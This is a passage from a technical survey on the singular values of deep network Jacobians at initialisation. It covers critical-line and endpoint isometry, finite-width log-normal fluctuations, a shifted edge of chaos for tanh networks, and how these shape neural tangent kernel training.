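Smooth functions also need a smaller q*. For erf(√π z/2), which has slope 1 at zero, the variance is close to Lπ²q*²/2 when q* is small, so q* must shrink like 1/√L to keep the variance fixed. At 100 layers, v = ¼ requires q* ≈ 0.024, compared with 0.11 for hard-tanh.

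Both limits require orthogonal weights. Pennington and colleagues show that no other kind of random weight matrix gives a stable distribution for an activation function with slope 1 at zero. This is because the relative variances in the addition rule are never negative, so any spread from the weights accumulates with each layer, and no choice of slopes can cancel it.

### The dispute about the critical endpoint

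In apparent contradiction, Combette and colleagues conclude that deep networks with activation functions such as tanh or sine cannot be isometric at the critical endpoint, even with orthogonal weights. One reason is that the mean squared singular value decays as 1/L, as derived in the previous section, so the singular values cannot all stay close to 1.

At the endpoint, the signal variance q keeps falling with depth, so the slopes keep getting closer to 1. For any smooth odd φ that bends towards the axis, layer ℓ contributes about 2/ℓ² to the relative variance, and these contributions have a finite sum. Orthogonal weights add nothing further, so the relative variance stays bounded at any depth. With Gaussian weights, the relative variance is L plus a bounded amount, so the standard deviation relative to the mean grows like √L.

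In the sine network from the earlier sections, with q = 1 at the first layer, the slopes contribute 0.86 to the relative variance over ten layers and about 1 in total. At 100 layers, the relative standard deviation is therefore about 1 with orthogonal weights and about 10 with Gaussian weights.

Combette and colleagues saw this difference in single networks, without averaging over draws. In a sine network with 64 layers of 512 neurons, the orthogonal spectrum drifted towards smaller values, while the Gaussian spectrum broadened until its smallest values approached machine precision. This fits the estimate for linear networks, which puts the median squared singular value near 2⁻⁶⁴ after 64 layers.

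Both groups use free probability, and their formulas for a single layer agree. They disagree because they make different assumptions about q. Pennington and colleagues take q to equal a positive q* in every layer, which is accurate on the critical line if the input is scaled to match. Combette and colleagues point out that this fails at the endpoint, where q* is zero and q approaches it only like 1/ℓ. They also keep the input fixed while the depth grows, whereas the limit with constant v moves the network closer to the endpoint as it gets deeper. For orthogonal weights and a smooth odd φ, the cases compare as follows:

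| Setting | Mean squared singular value | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Critical line, fixed q* | Stays at 1 | Grows like L |
| Critical line, q* shrinking like 1/√L | Stays at 1 | Tends to a constant |
| Endpoint, fixed input | Falls like 1/L | Bounded |

At the endpoint, a sine network of depth L whose first pre-activations have a small variance q₀ has a mean squared singular value of about 1/(1 + q₀L) and a relative variance of at most about 2q₀. All its singular values are therefore close to 1 as long as L is well below 1/q₀. Scaling down the input reduces q₀, so approximate isometry is possible at any chosen depth, but no fixed choice of weights and input size keeps it as the depth goes to infinity.

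The assumption about the input also matters on the critical line. If the signal starts with a variance q₀ that is small but well above q*, the first layers behave like those of a network at the endpoint, and the mean squared singular value drops to about q*/q₀ before it levels off. A network with a very small q* therefore needs equally small inputs.

Combette and colleagues prefer the endpoint because it preserves correlations between inputs, which drift towards 1 on the rest of the line. If q* shrinks with depth, however, the rest of the line mostly preserves them too. For a sine network with v = ¼, expanding the correlation map for small q* shows that two inputs with correlation 0.5 end at about 0.51, whatever the depth. Such a network is close to a random rotation, which explains both the preserved correlations and the near-isometry.

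### A few outputs instead of N

The spread looks very different when a network has only a few outputs. Combette and colleagues extended the addition rule to rectangular matrices. For n outputs and Gaussian weights, the relative variance is

(n/N)(L + the sum of V[D²] over the layers)

With n fixed and N going to infinity, this spread vanishes at any fixed depth. JJᵀ is an n × n matrix whose entries are inner products of the outputs' gradients. In a very wide network with N inputs, these gradients have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so the singular values are nearly equal. The network still shrinks some internal directions strongly, but n random output directions rarely align closely with them.

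For a classifier with 100 linear layers of 1,000 neurons, the formula gives a relative variance of 1 with ten outputs and 100 with 1,000 outputs. Simulated sine networks showed the predicted dependence on depth with as few as 16 outputs.

### Are the slopes free from the weights?

All these results assume that the weights and slopes are free, although the slopes depend partly on the weights. Pennington and colleagues did not prove this assumption. Collins and Hayase (2021) proved it for orthogonal weights in *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron*. Combette and colleagues credit the proof for Gaussian weights to Yang's *Tensor Programs III*.

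Collins and Hayase use the kind of extra rotation described earlier for Hayase's proof. It acts before W and leaves the incoming signal unchanged, so all the slopes stay the same too. These rotations act on the other N − 1 dimensions and are independent of the slopes. In a suitable basis, all the dependence between W and D is in one row or column. That row or column has no effect on averages over N directions as N grows, and a known theorem about random rotations shows that the rest of the matrix is free from the slopes.

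The theorem covers any fixed number of layers and a single input whose length grows like √N. It assumes zero biases and a continuous φ whose slope is bounded and continuous almost everywhere, such as ReLU, hard-tanh, tanh or erf. The theorem states that the weight matrices are free from one another and from the slope matrices taken together. The slope matrices are all diagonal and need not be free from each other, but a weight matrix always separates them in the product for J.

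Freeness determines the limiting histogram of the singular values, but not necessarily the largest singular value. A few outliers among N values do not change any moment of the histogram in the limit, so a result about the largest singular value needs a separate proof.

### Sparse and correlated weights

Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, study the largest singular value for ReLU networks whose weights are not independent Gaussians. They compare two matrix products with the same slopes, one built from the weights of interest and one from independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/N. At fixed depth, the ratio of their largest singular values tends to 1 as the width grows if the weights of interest meet either of two conditions. The first is that they are independent with mean zero and variance 2/N, and the largest of them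 shrinks fast enough with width. The second is that they are correlated Gaussians, and the correlation between any two of them shrinks faster than N^(−3/2)/log N.

The proof replaces the weight matrices one at a time. At each step, it holds the other layers fixed and uses recent inequalities from random matrix theory to bound how much the replacement can change the largest singular value.

Independent weights include those of randomly pruned networks, in which most weights are zero. Pruning lowers the variance, so the remaining weights must be scaled up to restore it, by a factor that depends on how one prunes. If we keep a random tenth of the weights, the variance falls to a tenth and the factor is √10 ≈ 3.2. If we keep the tenth with the largest magnitudes, the variance falls to about 44% of its original value and the factor is about 1.5.

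Dadoun and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified product, in which independent coin flips that do not depend on the weights replace the ReLU slopes. They support this approximation with arguments and simulations rather than a proof, a gap that the freeness proofs do not have. The theorem also does not cover the smaller singular values, which matter just as much for isometry.

### Contraction near one input and everywhere

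The largest singular value also determines whether a network is a contraction near an input, meaning that it moves all sufficiently nearby points closer together. Berlyand and colleagues study this for autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrower layer. Repeatedly feeding the output back in as input may lead to a fixed point, an input that the network reproduces exactly. If the largest singular value there is below 1, nearby inputs converge to that fixed point.

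For random ReLU autoencoders, the largest singular value has an exponential growth rate of ½ ln(σw²/2) per layer, so it shrinks with depth when σw² is below 2 and grows when σw² is above 2. At σw² = 2 the rate is zero. This fits the √L growth found by Pennington and colleagues, since √L grows more slowly than any exponential.

The result applies to an input chosen before drawing the weights, and convergence from every starting point is a stronger requirement. Without biases, zero is always a fixed point of a ReLU network. Berlyand and colleagues proved that a sufficiently deep random autoencoder draws every input towards zero, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in the width, if σw² is below 1. (In this theorem all layers have width N except one narrower layer, whose width is a fixed fraction of N.)

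The gap between 1 and 2 comes from inputs chosen after seeing the weights. For an input chosen before the weights are drawn, about half the neurons in each layer are active, and the signal's length changes by a factor of σw/√2 per layer. An input chosen afterwards can activate neurons that respond strongly to it. The proof bounds the growth for the worst such input by a factor of about σw per layer, using an inequality that compares the maximum of one Gaussian process with that of a simpler one. For σw² between 1 and 2, a deep network therefore contracts around almost any given input, but it has not been proved that repeated passes take every input to zero.

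## What changes when the width is finite?

In the infinite-width limit, a 100-layer ReLU network with He initialisation preserves the length of a small input change in any fixed direction. With 100 neurons in each layer, the squared length is still preserved on average over random draws of the weights. But in a typical network it shrinks to about 8% of its starting value, and in about one network in six to less than 1%.

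The size of this effect depends on the depth divided by the width, L/N. Taking the width to infinity first makes this ratio zero however much the depth grows afterwards, so the infinite-width formulas omit the effect.

### A random walk in the log squared norm

Let v be a unit vector of small changes entering a layer. With Gaussian weights of variance 2/N, the entries of Wv are √(2/N) gᵢ, where the gᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. ReLU multiplies each entry by its slope sᵢ, which is 0 or 1. The layer therefore multiplies the squared length by

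R = (2/N) Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ²

The slopes sᵢ depend on the same weights as the gᵢ, but each sᵢ is independent of gᵢ². Reversing the sign of neuron i's bias and all its incoming weights switches sᵢ between 0 and 1 and leaves gᵢ² unchanged. Both signs are equally likely, so sᵢ is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, whatever the value of gᵢ². R therefore has the same distribution regardless of the layers below, and the factors from different layers are independent.

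Each term sᵢgᵢ² has mean ½ and mean square 3/2, so its variance is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. R is the sum of N such terms multiplied by 2/N, so it has mean 1 and variance 5/N. Writing R = 1 + ε and expanding the logarithm gives ln R ≈ ε − ε²/2, which has mean about −5/(2N) and variance about 5/N.

The squared norm after L layers is the product of L such factors, so its logarithm is a random walk with L independent steps:

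mean of the log squared norm ≈ −5L/(2N)

variance of the log squared norm ≈ 5L/N

By the central limit theorem, the logarithm of the squared norm is approximately Gaussian, so the squared norm is approximately log-normal. When the width N and depth L are both 100, the logarithm has mean −2.5 and variance 5, and the median squared norm is e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.08.

The downward drift occurs because each layer multiplies the squared norm by a random factor. A quantity that grows by half in one layer and shrinks by half in the next ends at 75% of its starting value, although the two factors average 1. The mean squared norm stays at 1 only because a few networks have very large values. If the distribution is log-normal, 13% of networks with N = L = 100 have a squared norm above 1, and the top 1% contribute nearly half of the mean.

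The same formulas show how quickly the effect sets in:

| L/N | Median squared norm | Range of the middle 68% of networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.38 to 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.009 to 0.77 |

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved the log-normal limit for ReLU networks whose layers have different widths n₁, n₂, and so on. The logarithm then has mean −β/2 and variance β, with

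β = 5(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_L)

The theorem does not require Gaussian weights, only a symmetric distribution with finite moments in which no single value has positive probability. The shape of the distribution affects β only through the first layer, because in later layers the effect of a change in the input is spread over many neurons. For uniform weights, N = 100 and a change in a single input coordinate, the correction to β is −0.024, compared with a total of 5.

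### The order of the limits

The log squared norm converges to zero as the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, and drifts to −∞ as the depth goes to infinity at fixed width. (Hanin and Nica's paper prints ∞ for the second limit, but each step has a negative mean.) The log-normal distribution appears only when depth and width grow together.

The overall histogram of singular values is less sensitive to the order of the limits. For linear networks, Hanin and Nica note that the L-th roots of the singular values have density 2x between 0 and 1 whichever limit comes first. This agrees with the previous section's estimate of (1 − k/N)ᴸ for the k-th largest squared singular value. The fluctuations of the largest singular value do depend on the order. Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, showed that when depth and width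 grow together, the histogram for linear networks does not depend on the distribution of the weights.

### Paths that meet

The exponential growth with L/N also follows from counting paths. Each entry of J is a sum over paths from one input to one output through one neuron in each layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise.

Because the weights have mean zero, the mean of the squared norm involves only one path at a time, paired with itself. The mean of the squared norm's square involves two paths at a time. In a layer of N neurons, two random paths pass through the same neuron with probability 1/N, and when they do, their contribution is multiplied by about 6. A factor of 3 comes from the mean fourth power of a standard Gaussian, and a factor of 2 arises because one neuron is active with probability ½, while two are both active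 with probability ¼. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean of the squared norm's square by about 1 + 5/N, and L layers multiply it by about e^(5L/N).

Hanin, in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (2018), used exact path sums to study single entries of J. Their mean square is the same at every depth, but their mean fourth power grows exponentially with S, the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths. For Gaussian weights, Hanin proved that this growth is between e^(S/2) and e^(18S), up to constant factors. The coefficient of S for the squared norm, 5, lies within this range.

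Hanin also shows that the variance of the squared entries within one network, averaged over draws of the weights, grows exponentially with S. The entries in a given network therefore don't all grow or shrink together, and a single rescaling would not correct them.

One layer of 10 neurons contributes as much to S, the sum of reciprocal widths, as ten layers of 100. For a given depth and total number of neurons, S is smallest when all the layers have the same width. As the depth grows without limit, S stays finite only if later layers are wider. Widths that grow in proportion to the layer number are not enough, but widths that grow like its square are.

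Finite width also makes the outputs less Gaussian. With the hidden layers fixed, the output of a bias-free ReLU network is Gaussian, with a variance proportional to the squared norm of the last hidden layer's activations. That squared norm follows the same random walk. The mean fourth power of a zero-mean Gaussian is 3 times its squared variance, but for the network's output the factor is about 3e^(5L/N), which is 4.9 at L/N = 0.1 and 445 at L/N = 1. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) notes that the limiting distribution of such a network's output at one input depends on L/N, but that the joint limit of depth and width remains largely open in general.

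### Lyapunov exponents at a fixed width

Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, keep the width fixed and let the depth go to infinity. They study bias-free networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero. They prove a law of large numbers for the norm of X_ℓ, the vector of activations after ℓ layers. With probability one, ln‖X_ℓ‖/ℓ converges to a fixed number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, so the norm changes roughly like e^(λℓ).

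The result also describes the Jacobian J. As with bias-free ReLU, the radial derivative at an input of length 1 equals the output, so the derivative has length ‖X_ℓ‖. With Gaussian weights, the coin-flip argument extends to leaky ReLU, and the derivative in every other fixed direction has the same exponent.

Kogler and colleagues derive λ as a one-dimensional integral and list its values. For He initialisation, with the weight variance adjusted for α, and for orthogonal weights with the corresponding scale, they include:

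| Width | He, α = 0.1 | Orthogonal, α = 0.1 | He, α = 0.01 | Orthogonal, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.822 | −0.533 | −1.435 | −1.146 |
| 8 | −0.188 | −0.123 | −0.214 | −0.149 |
| 32 | −0.040 | −0.024 | −0.041 | −0.025 |
| 128 | −0.010 | −0.006 | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Every value is negative, so signals and derivatives vanish at all these widths if the network is deep enough. With He initialisation, α = 0.1 and a width of 8, 100 layers shrink the norm to about seven billionths of its starting value. At a width of 128, they shrink it to about 37%.

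For wide layers with He initialisation, the exponent is close to −C/(4N), where

C = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/(1 + α²)²

As α goes to zero, C goes to 5. The exponent λ describes the norm, so the squared norm has twice this drift, −5/(2N), which agrees with the random walk above.

α matters much more in narrow layers than in wide ones. At a width of 2, both neurons have negative pre-activations in a quarter of the layers, and each of these layers multiplies the whole signal by α. This is why λ is so much lower for α = 0.01 than for α = 0.1.

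For plain ReLU, with α = 0, Kogler and colleagues prove that the law of large numbers fails. If every neuron in a layer is inactive, the signal becomes exactly zero, and without biases it stays zero. This happens in each layer with probability 2^(−N), so at a fixed width N it eventually happens with probability one. The average wait is 256 layers at width 8 and about 10³⁰ layers at width 100. The failure therefore occurs in the infinite-depth limit but does not affect networks of ordinary width, where the random walk remains a good description.

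For a wide ReLU network, setting the weight variance to σw² ≈ 2e^(5/(2N)), or about 2.05 at a width of 100, makes the drift zero. The logarithm still fluctuates. Kogler and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for leaky ReLU in which its standard deviation grows like the square root of the depth. At N = L = 100, the corrected ReLU network has a median squared norm of about 1, but the mean is now e^(2.5) ≈ 12, and no choice of σw² keeps both at 1.

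### The edge of chaos moves for tanh

In a tanh network, the signal variance settles near q*, so the norm of the activations does not drift indefinitely. The length of a small change still can. Caesar follows the logarithm of its squared length, which increases in each layer by

s = ln σw² + ln[(1/N) Σⱼ φ′(zⱼ)²ηⱼ²]

Here ηⱼ is the change in the pre-activation of neuron j, scaled to have variance 1. At infinite width, the average in brackets equals P(q*), the mean squared slope, and every step is ln χ. At finite width the steps vary, and after the first few layers they have

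drift per layer = ln χ + a/N

variance per layer = b/N

where b includes the correlations between successive steps. Caesar's formula for a is

a = −½(3P₄/P² − 1) + 2q*(P′/P) N E[r²] + (P′/P) N E[x] + ½(P″/P − P′²/P²) N E[x²]

Here P₄ is the mean fourth power of the slope, and the primes on P denote derivatives with respect to q. The quantity x is the difference between one network's signal variance and q*, and r is the correlation between the change and the pre-activations in one layer. The averages of r², x and x² are of order 1/N, so multiplying them by N leaves constants that depend only on φ and the position on the critical line.

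The largest contribution is −½(3P₄/P² − 1), which comes from averaging over a finite number of neurons, as in the ReLU calculation. In the notation of the previous section, it equals −1 − (3/2)V[D²], which is −1 for a linear network and −2.5 for ReLU. For tanh, the remaining terms account for two further effects. A fluctuation in the signal variance changes all the slopes at once, and a change aligned with the pre-activations is largest at the neurons where tanh is flattest.

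At σb² = 0.05, the infinite-width edge of chaos is at σw² = 1.761, where q* = 0.57 and a = −1.68. Because a is negative, a small change shrinks in a typical network even though χ = 1. At a width of 64, the squared length of the change falls by a factor of about 14 over 100 layers.

To stop this shrinkage, ln χ must equal −a/N. Caesar calls the settings that satisfy this condition the finite-width edge of chaos. To first order, the required increase in weight variance at a fixed bias variance is

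Δσw² = −a/(N · ∂ln χ/∂σw²)

which is 7.9/N at σb² = 0.05. The shift is this large because χ responds weakly to σw². Larger weights multiply every change by more, but they also raise the settled signal variance and push more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh. These lower slopes cancel more than half of the gain. If one lowers σb² at the same time to keep q* fixed, the shift in σw² is only about 3/N.

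The formula for Δσw² fails near the endpoint of the critical line at (1, 0). Without biases, ln χ is approximately (σw² − 1)²/3, which has zero slope at the endpoint, so the shift there is of order 1/√N instead of 1/N. In Caesar's calculation, the bias-free edge is at σw² = 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256.

### How well the correction works

Caesar tested the formulas by simulation without sampling any weight matrices. Given a layer's pre-activations and the small changes in them, the corresponding pairs in the next layer are independent draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian, whose variances and covariance are averages over the current layer. Sampling these pairs layer by layer is exact for Gaussian weights at any width and takes much less computation than running the network.

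At widths of 64 and 256, the drift on the infinite-width edge matched a/N to within 2% for q* between 0.02 and 1. The edge's shift agreed with the formula within statistical error at widths of 256 and above. At a width of 64, the measured shift was 0.14 instead of the predicted 0.12, which is consistent with corrections of order 1/N².

The formula for a requires the signal variance to settle in far fewer than N layers. For tanh, this means q* must be much larger than 1/(2N). At a width of 16 and q* = 0.02, the condition fails, and the measured drift was −0.64/N instead of the predicted −1.02/N.

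Because the squared norm of a backpropagated error in a random direction has the same distribution as that of a forward change, the correction applies to gradients as well. Caesar measured gradients in tanh networks of width 64, using explicit weight matrices, at 96 layers below the output:

| Setting at σb² = 0.05 | σw² | Median squared gradient relative to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width edge of chaos | 1.761 | 0.08 |
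| Finite-width edge of chaos | 1.884 | 0.83 |

The second value is slightly below 1 because σw² = 1.884 comes from the first-order formula, which leaves a small negative drift. On the infinite-width edge, the middle half of the networks had values between 0.015 and 0.43.

Within a single network, the change in distance also depends on the inputs. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of 64 neurons, on the infinite-width edge. The distance shrank for 93% of the pairs. About 40% of the variance in the log distance was common to all the pairs in a network, and the rest was specific to each pair. Rescaling a network's weights can therefore correct only part of the variation.

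### Why averages and typical networks disagree

The finite-width edge lies at a larger σw² for a typical network, but at a smaller one for the average over networks. If the log squared length is approximately Gaussian after L layers, with mean aL/N and variance bL/N on the infinite-width edge, then

typical squared length ≈ e^(aL/N)

mean squared length ≈ e^((a + b/2)L/N)

For ReLU, a = −2.5 and b = 5, so the exponent of the mean is zero. For tanh at σb² = 0.05, b is 3.99 and the exponent is about +0.32L/N, so the mean grows while the typical value shrinks. In the experiment above, the mean squared gradient was 1.6 and the median was 0.08. By this estimate, keeping the mean constant would require reducing σw² by roughly 1.5/N.

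In tanh networks, the mean squared length grows because the changes in log squared length at successive layers are positively correlated. If the signal variance falls below q*, it stays low for several layers, and the tanh slopes stay high. These runs increase the variance of the log squared length, which raises the mean by more than the negative drift lowers it. The log-normal estimate is rough because the mean depends on the far tail of the distribution. Along the critical line, the measured growth rate of the mean was between 0.1/N and 0.8/N per layer at widths N of 64 and 256.

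Caesar uses this difference to explain a disagreement in earlier work. Two calculations had found no shift of the critical point at order 1/N, whereas simulations had found the transition at a larger weight variance. The calculations expanded averages over networks in powers of L/N, so a growth factor e^(cL/N) appeared as 1 + cL/N + …, which looks like a correction to the size of the signal rather than a shift of the critical point. The shift becomes visible only when the depth is comparable to the width, where one must sum the whole series. The simulations followed single networks, so they measured typical behaviour.

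If two inputs are not close together, their average decorrelation ε = 1 − c can fall faster than the infinite-width theory predicts. On the edge of chaos, each layer reduces ε by κε². Fluctuations raise the mean of ε² above the square of the mean of ε, which speeds up the average decline. The typical value of ε falls even faster than the average.

### Orthogonal weights remove part of the noise

With orthogonal weights, only the slopes can make the length of a change fluctuate, because each weight matrix multiplies every length by exactly σw.

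ReLU keeps a random selection of the entries, so the squared norm still fluctuates. The variance of the factor R falls from about 5/N to 3/N, and the drift of the log squared norm changes from −5/(2N) to −3/(2N). At N = L = 100, the median squared norm is about 0.22 instead of 0.08. The exponents for α = 0.01 in the table above are also in a ratio of about 3 to 5 at widths 32 and 128.

The benefit is greater for tanh because its slopes can all be close to 1. At σb² = 0.05, Caesar's theory gives a = −0.51 with orthogonal weights, compared with −1.68 with Gaussian ones, and the measured shift of the edge is about a quarter of the Gaussian shift. For q* of 0.15 and above, the measured drift is 13 to 18% smaller in magnitude than predicted. At q* = 0.4, it is −0.292/N instead of −0.354/N. Part of the gap may arise because the theory treats each pre-activation as exactly Gaussian, which is only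 approximately true for orthogonal weights, but nobody has yet calculated the correction.

Combette and colleagues find that, at the critical endpoint, Gaussian weights add a relative variance of order 1/N to the size of the signal at every layer, or L/N over the whole network. The activation function adds only about q²/N per layer, and these contributions have a finite sum because q falls like 1/ℓ. With orthogonal weights, the relative variance therefore stays of order 1/N at any depth. The correlation between two inputs deviates from its infinite-width value by about √(L/N) with Gaussian weights and 1/√N with orthogonal ones.

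### When the infinite-width formulas can be trusted

For ReLU networks with He initialisation, the mean squared norm equals its infinite-width value at every width and depth. The typical squared norm is within 5% of that value if the width is at least 50 times the depth. But at 50 times the depth, the log squared norm still has a standard deviation of about 0.32 across networks. Reducing this to 0.1 requires a width of 500 times the depth, or 5,000 neurons per layer for a ten-layer network.

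Gaussian tanh networks need similar widths, since their variance per layer is about 4/N instead of 5/N. Orthogonal tanh networks can be much narrower, because their measured variance per layer at q* = 0.15 is 0.26/N, about a fourteenth of the Gaussian value.

A simulated average can be misleading even when the formula for the mean is exact. In a ReLU network four times as deep as it is wide, the log squared norm has mean −10 and variance 20. The mean squared norm is still 1, but only because a few networks in a million have very large norms, so the average over a simulation of a thousand networks would almost certainly be far below 1.

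These guidelines apply to networks with independently drawn weights in each layer. A recurrent network uses the same weight matrix at every time step, so its random errors do not average out in the same way. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) describes how deviations in recurrent networks of width N build up after about √N steps, compared with about N layers in a feedforward network. For a width of 10,000, that is about 100 steps instead of 10,000 layers.

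## How do the derivatives affect gradient descent?

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and these derivatives contain pieces of the input-output Jacobian. Let s_ℓ be the vector entering layer ℓ, which is the input x for the first layer and the activations of the layer below for every other. Let J_ℓ be the partial Jacobian from layer ℓ's pre-activations to the outputs. For an error u at the output, the gradient for the weights of layer ℓ is the matrix

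(J_ℓᵀu) s_ℓᵀ

As in the two-neuron example, each entry of the gradient matrix is an error times an incoming signal. The length of the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is ‖J_ℓᵀu‖ times ‖s_ℓ‖. A layer therefore gets a small gradient if little error reaches it from above or little signal reaches it from below.

### Early and late layers

Once the signal variance has settled, every layer receives a signal of the same size, and only the errors differ. Each layer that an error passes on its way down multiplies its mean squared length by χ. The typical weight gradient, relative to that of the output layer, is then:

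| Layers between the weights and the output | χ = 0.9 | χ = 1 | χ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1 | 117 |

The layers' effects on the output are more unequal than the table suggests, because the gradient determines both how far a weight moves and how much the output changes as it moves. At χ = 0.9, a gradient step on the weights 100 layers below the output changes the output 0.00003 times as much as a step on the output weights at the same learning rate. At χ = 1.1 the ratio is 14,000, and a learning rate small enough for the early layers barely changes the late ones.

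### A kernel built from partial Jacobians

To see the effect of all the layers together, take a network with one output f and train it on squared error. A step of size η on a training input x′ whose error is r changes the output at another input x by −ηrΘ(x, x′), to first order in η. Here Θ is the NTK, the inner product of the weight gradients at x and x′. Each layer's gradient is a product of an error and a signal, so its share of the inner product also splits in two:

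Θ(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ (s_ℓ · s′_ℓ)(J_ℓ J′_ℓᵀ)

where primes mark quantities at x′. In the two-neuron example at the start, for the first output and x′ = x, the first layer contributes 0.59 and the second 0.58.

In a wide network s_ℓ · s′_ℓ is a sum of N terms, so it grows with the width. The usual remedy is to write each weight as σw/√N times a trainable number of variance 1, and each bias as σb times such a number. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, note that training is then the same as before, except for a width-dependent factor in the step sizes. The factor σw²/N turns the inner product of the signals into the output kernel of layer ℓ minus σb², and the gradient for the biases supplies the missing σb². The product of partial Jacobians tends to a product of the factors χ_k(x, x′) = σw² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)], where u and v are now the pre-activations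 at the two inputs in layer k. The infinite-width kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ K_ℓ(x, x′) · χ_ℓ χ_{ℓ+1} ⋯ χ_{L−1}

An equivalent rule computes the kernel one layer at a time, multiplying the kernel so far by χ_ℓ and adding K_{ℓ+1}. The rule needs only the averages that give the covariances of the outputs and derivatives. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) starts from this rule. If the network has several outputs, the kernel has the same value for each, and in the limit a step that corrects one output does not change the others.

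### Eigenvalues, step size and training time

For m training inputs, the values of Θ form an m × m matrix. If r is now the vector of all m errors, one step of gradient descent replaces r by (I − ηΘ)r. The part of r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is therefore multiplied by 1 − ημ.

If η is above 2/μmax, where μmax is the largest eigenvalue, this factor is below −1 for the corresponding eigenvector, and the error oscillates with growing size. With η near 1/μmax, an error along an eigenvector of eigenvalue μ takes about μmax/μ steps to fall by a factor of e. The slowest part takes μmax/μmin steps, which is the condition number. Combette and colleagues stress that a large μmax does no harm in itself because a smaller η cancels it, so only the spread of the eigenvalues slows training.

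Suppose there are 100 inputs, with Θ equal to 1 for an input paired with itself and 0.9 for any two different inputs. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1, and its eigenvector corresponds to raising all the outputs equally. The other 99 eigenvalues are 0.1 and correspond to changes that raise some outputs and lower others. With η = 1/90.1, the network fits the average label in one step but needs about 900 steps to reduce the remaining errors by a factor of e.

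Lee and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide networks follow this linear description throughout training if μmin is positive and η is below 2/(μmin + μmax). Xiao and colleagues found that training failed in their ten-layer networks once η exceeded a multiple of 1/μmax that stayed fixed across a range of weight variances.

### What depth does to the kernel

Xiao and colleagues worked out the kernel matrix at large depth for smooth S-shaped activation functions, with inputs scaled so that q starts at q*. The matrix always approaches the form in the example above, with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else.

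In the ordered phase with biases, the factors below 1 suppress the contributions of all but the last few layers. By then the inputs have nearly identical pre-activations, so all entries of the kernel Θ tend to the same value, q*(1 + χ + χ² + …) = q*/(1 − χ). A training step can shift the outputs together but can hardly separate them, because separating them depends on the gap between Θ(x, x) and Θ(x, x′). The inputs still differ by an amount of order χ^ℓ at layer ℓ, and the layers above multiply that difference by χ^(L−ℓ). Each of the L layers therefore adds about χᴸ to the gap, and the condition number grows like χ^(−L)/L. At χ = 0.9, going from 50 layers to 100 multiplies the number of training steps needed by about 100. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* reported an early sign of this problem in 2019, when training with the kernel already failed at 30 layers in the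 ordered phase.

Chaotic networks have the opposite problem. The diagonal of Θ grows like χᴸ while the other entries stay bounded. After 30 layers of the earlier chaotic sine network (σw² = 2), Θ(x, x) is about 1,000, while the entry for two inputs with initial correlation 0.5 is below 1. The matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, so the condition number tends to 1 and the network learns every label at the same speed. But a gradient step on one input barely changes the output for any other, including inputs outside the training set. If the labels average zero, the mean prediction for a new input falls like L(χ(c*)/χ)ᴸ, where c* is the correlation at which different inputs settle. In the sine example, the exponential part falls by a factor of e every 3.5 layers. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which assign unrelated values to similar inputs.

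On the critical line, every layer adds q* to the diagonal, which is therefore Lq*. For two different inputs, K_ℓ also approaches q*, but the derivatives decorrelate, and for a smooth φ the factors from layer ℓ to the output multiply to about (ℓ/L)². Summing (ℓ/L)² over the layers gives L/3, so the other entries are a third of the diagonal. For critical ReLU the power is 3 instead of 2, and they are a quarter of it. The condition numbers are

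Smooth φ: (m + 2)/2

ReLU: (m + 3)/3

For 1,000 training inputs, these are 501 and about 334 at any depth. The eigenvalues grow with the depth L, so the step size has to shrink as 1/L, but the number of steps does not increase. Predictions for new inputs fade only as 1/L, since in the limit the kernel has the same value for every pair of different inputs.

Xiao and colleagues compared these predictions with convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. If such networks don't average over positions at the end, their kernel at large depth is nearly the same as that of fully connected networks. The researchers trained networks with 400 combinations of depth and weight variance on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Deep in the chaotic phase, all the networks reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, which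 is no better than guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but what the networks learned carried over better to new images. The calculated depth scales matched the boundaries where training failed in the ordered phase and generalisation failed in the chaotic phase.

The paper also found that applying dropout just before the output layer remedies slow training in the ordered phase by keeping the condition number finite at any depth. This dropout acts like a constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. Dropout in every layer, by contrast, limits how far correlations can travel.

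### The endpoint, where the Jacobian decays

At the endpoint of the critical line, the mean squared size of J falls like 1/L for a smooth odd activation function such as tanh. The signal variance falls too, and the two decays compensate for each other in the kernel, so the fall in J does not by itself imply that training will be difficult.

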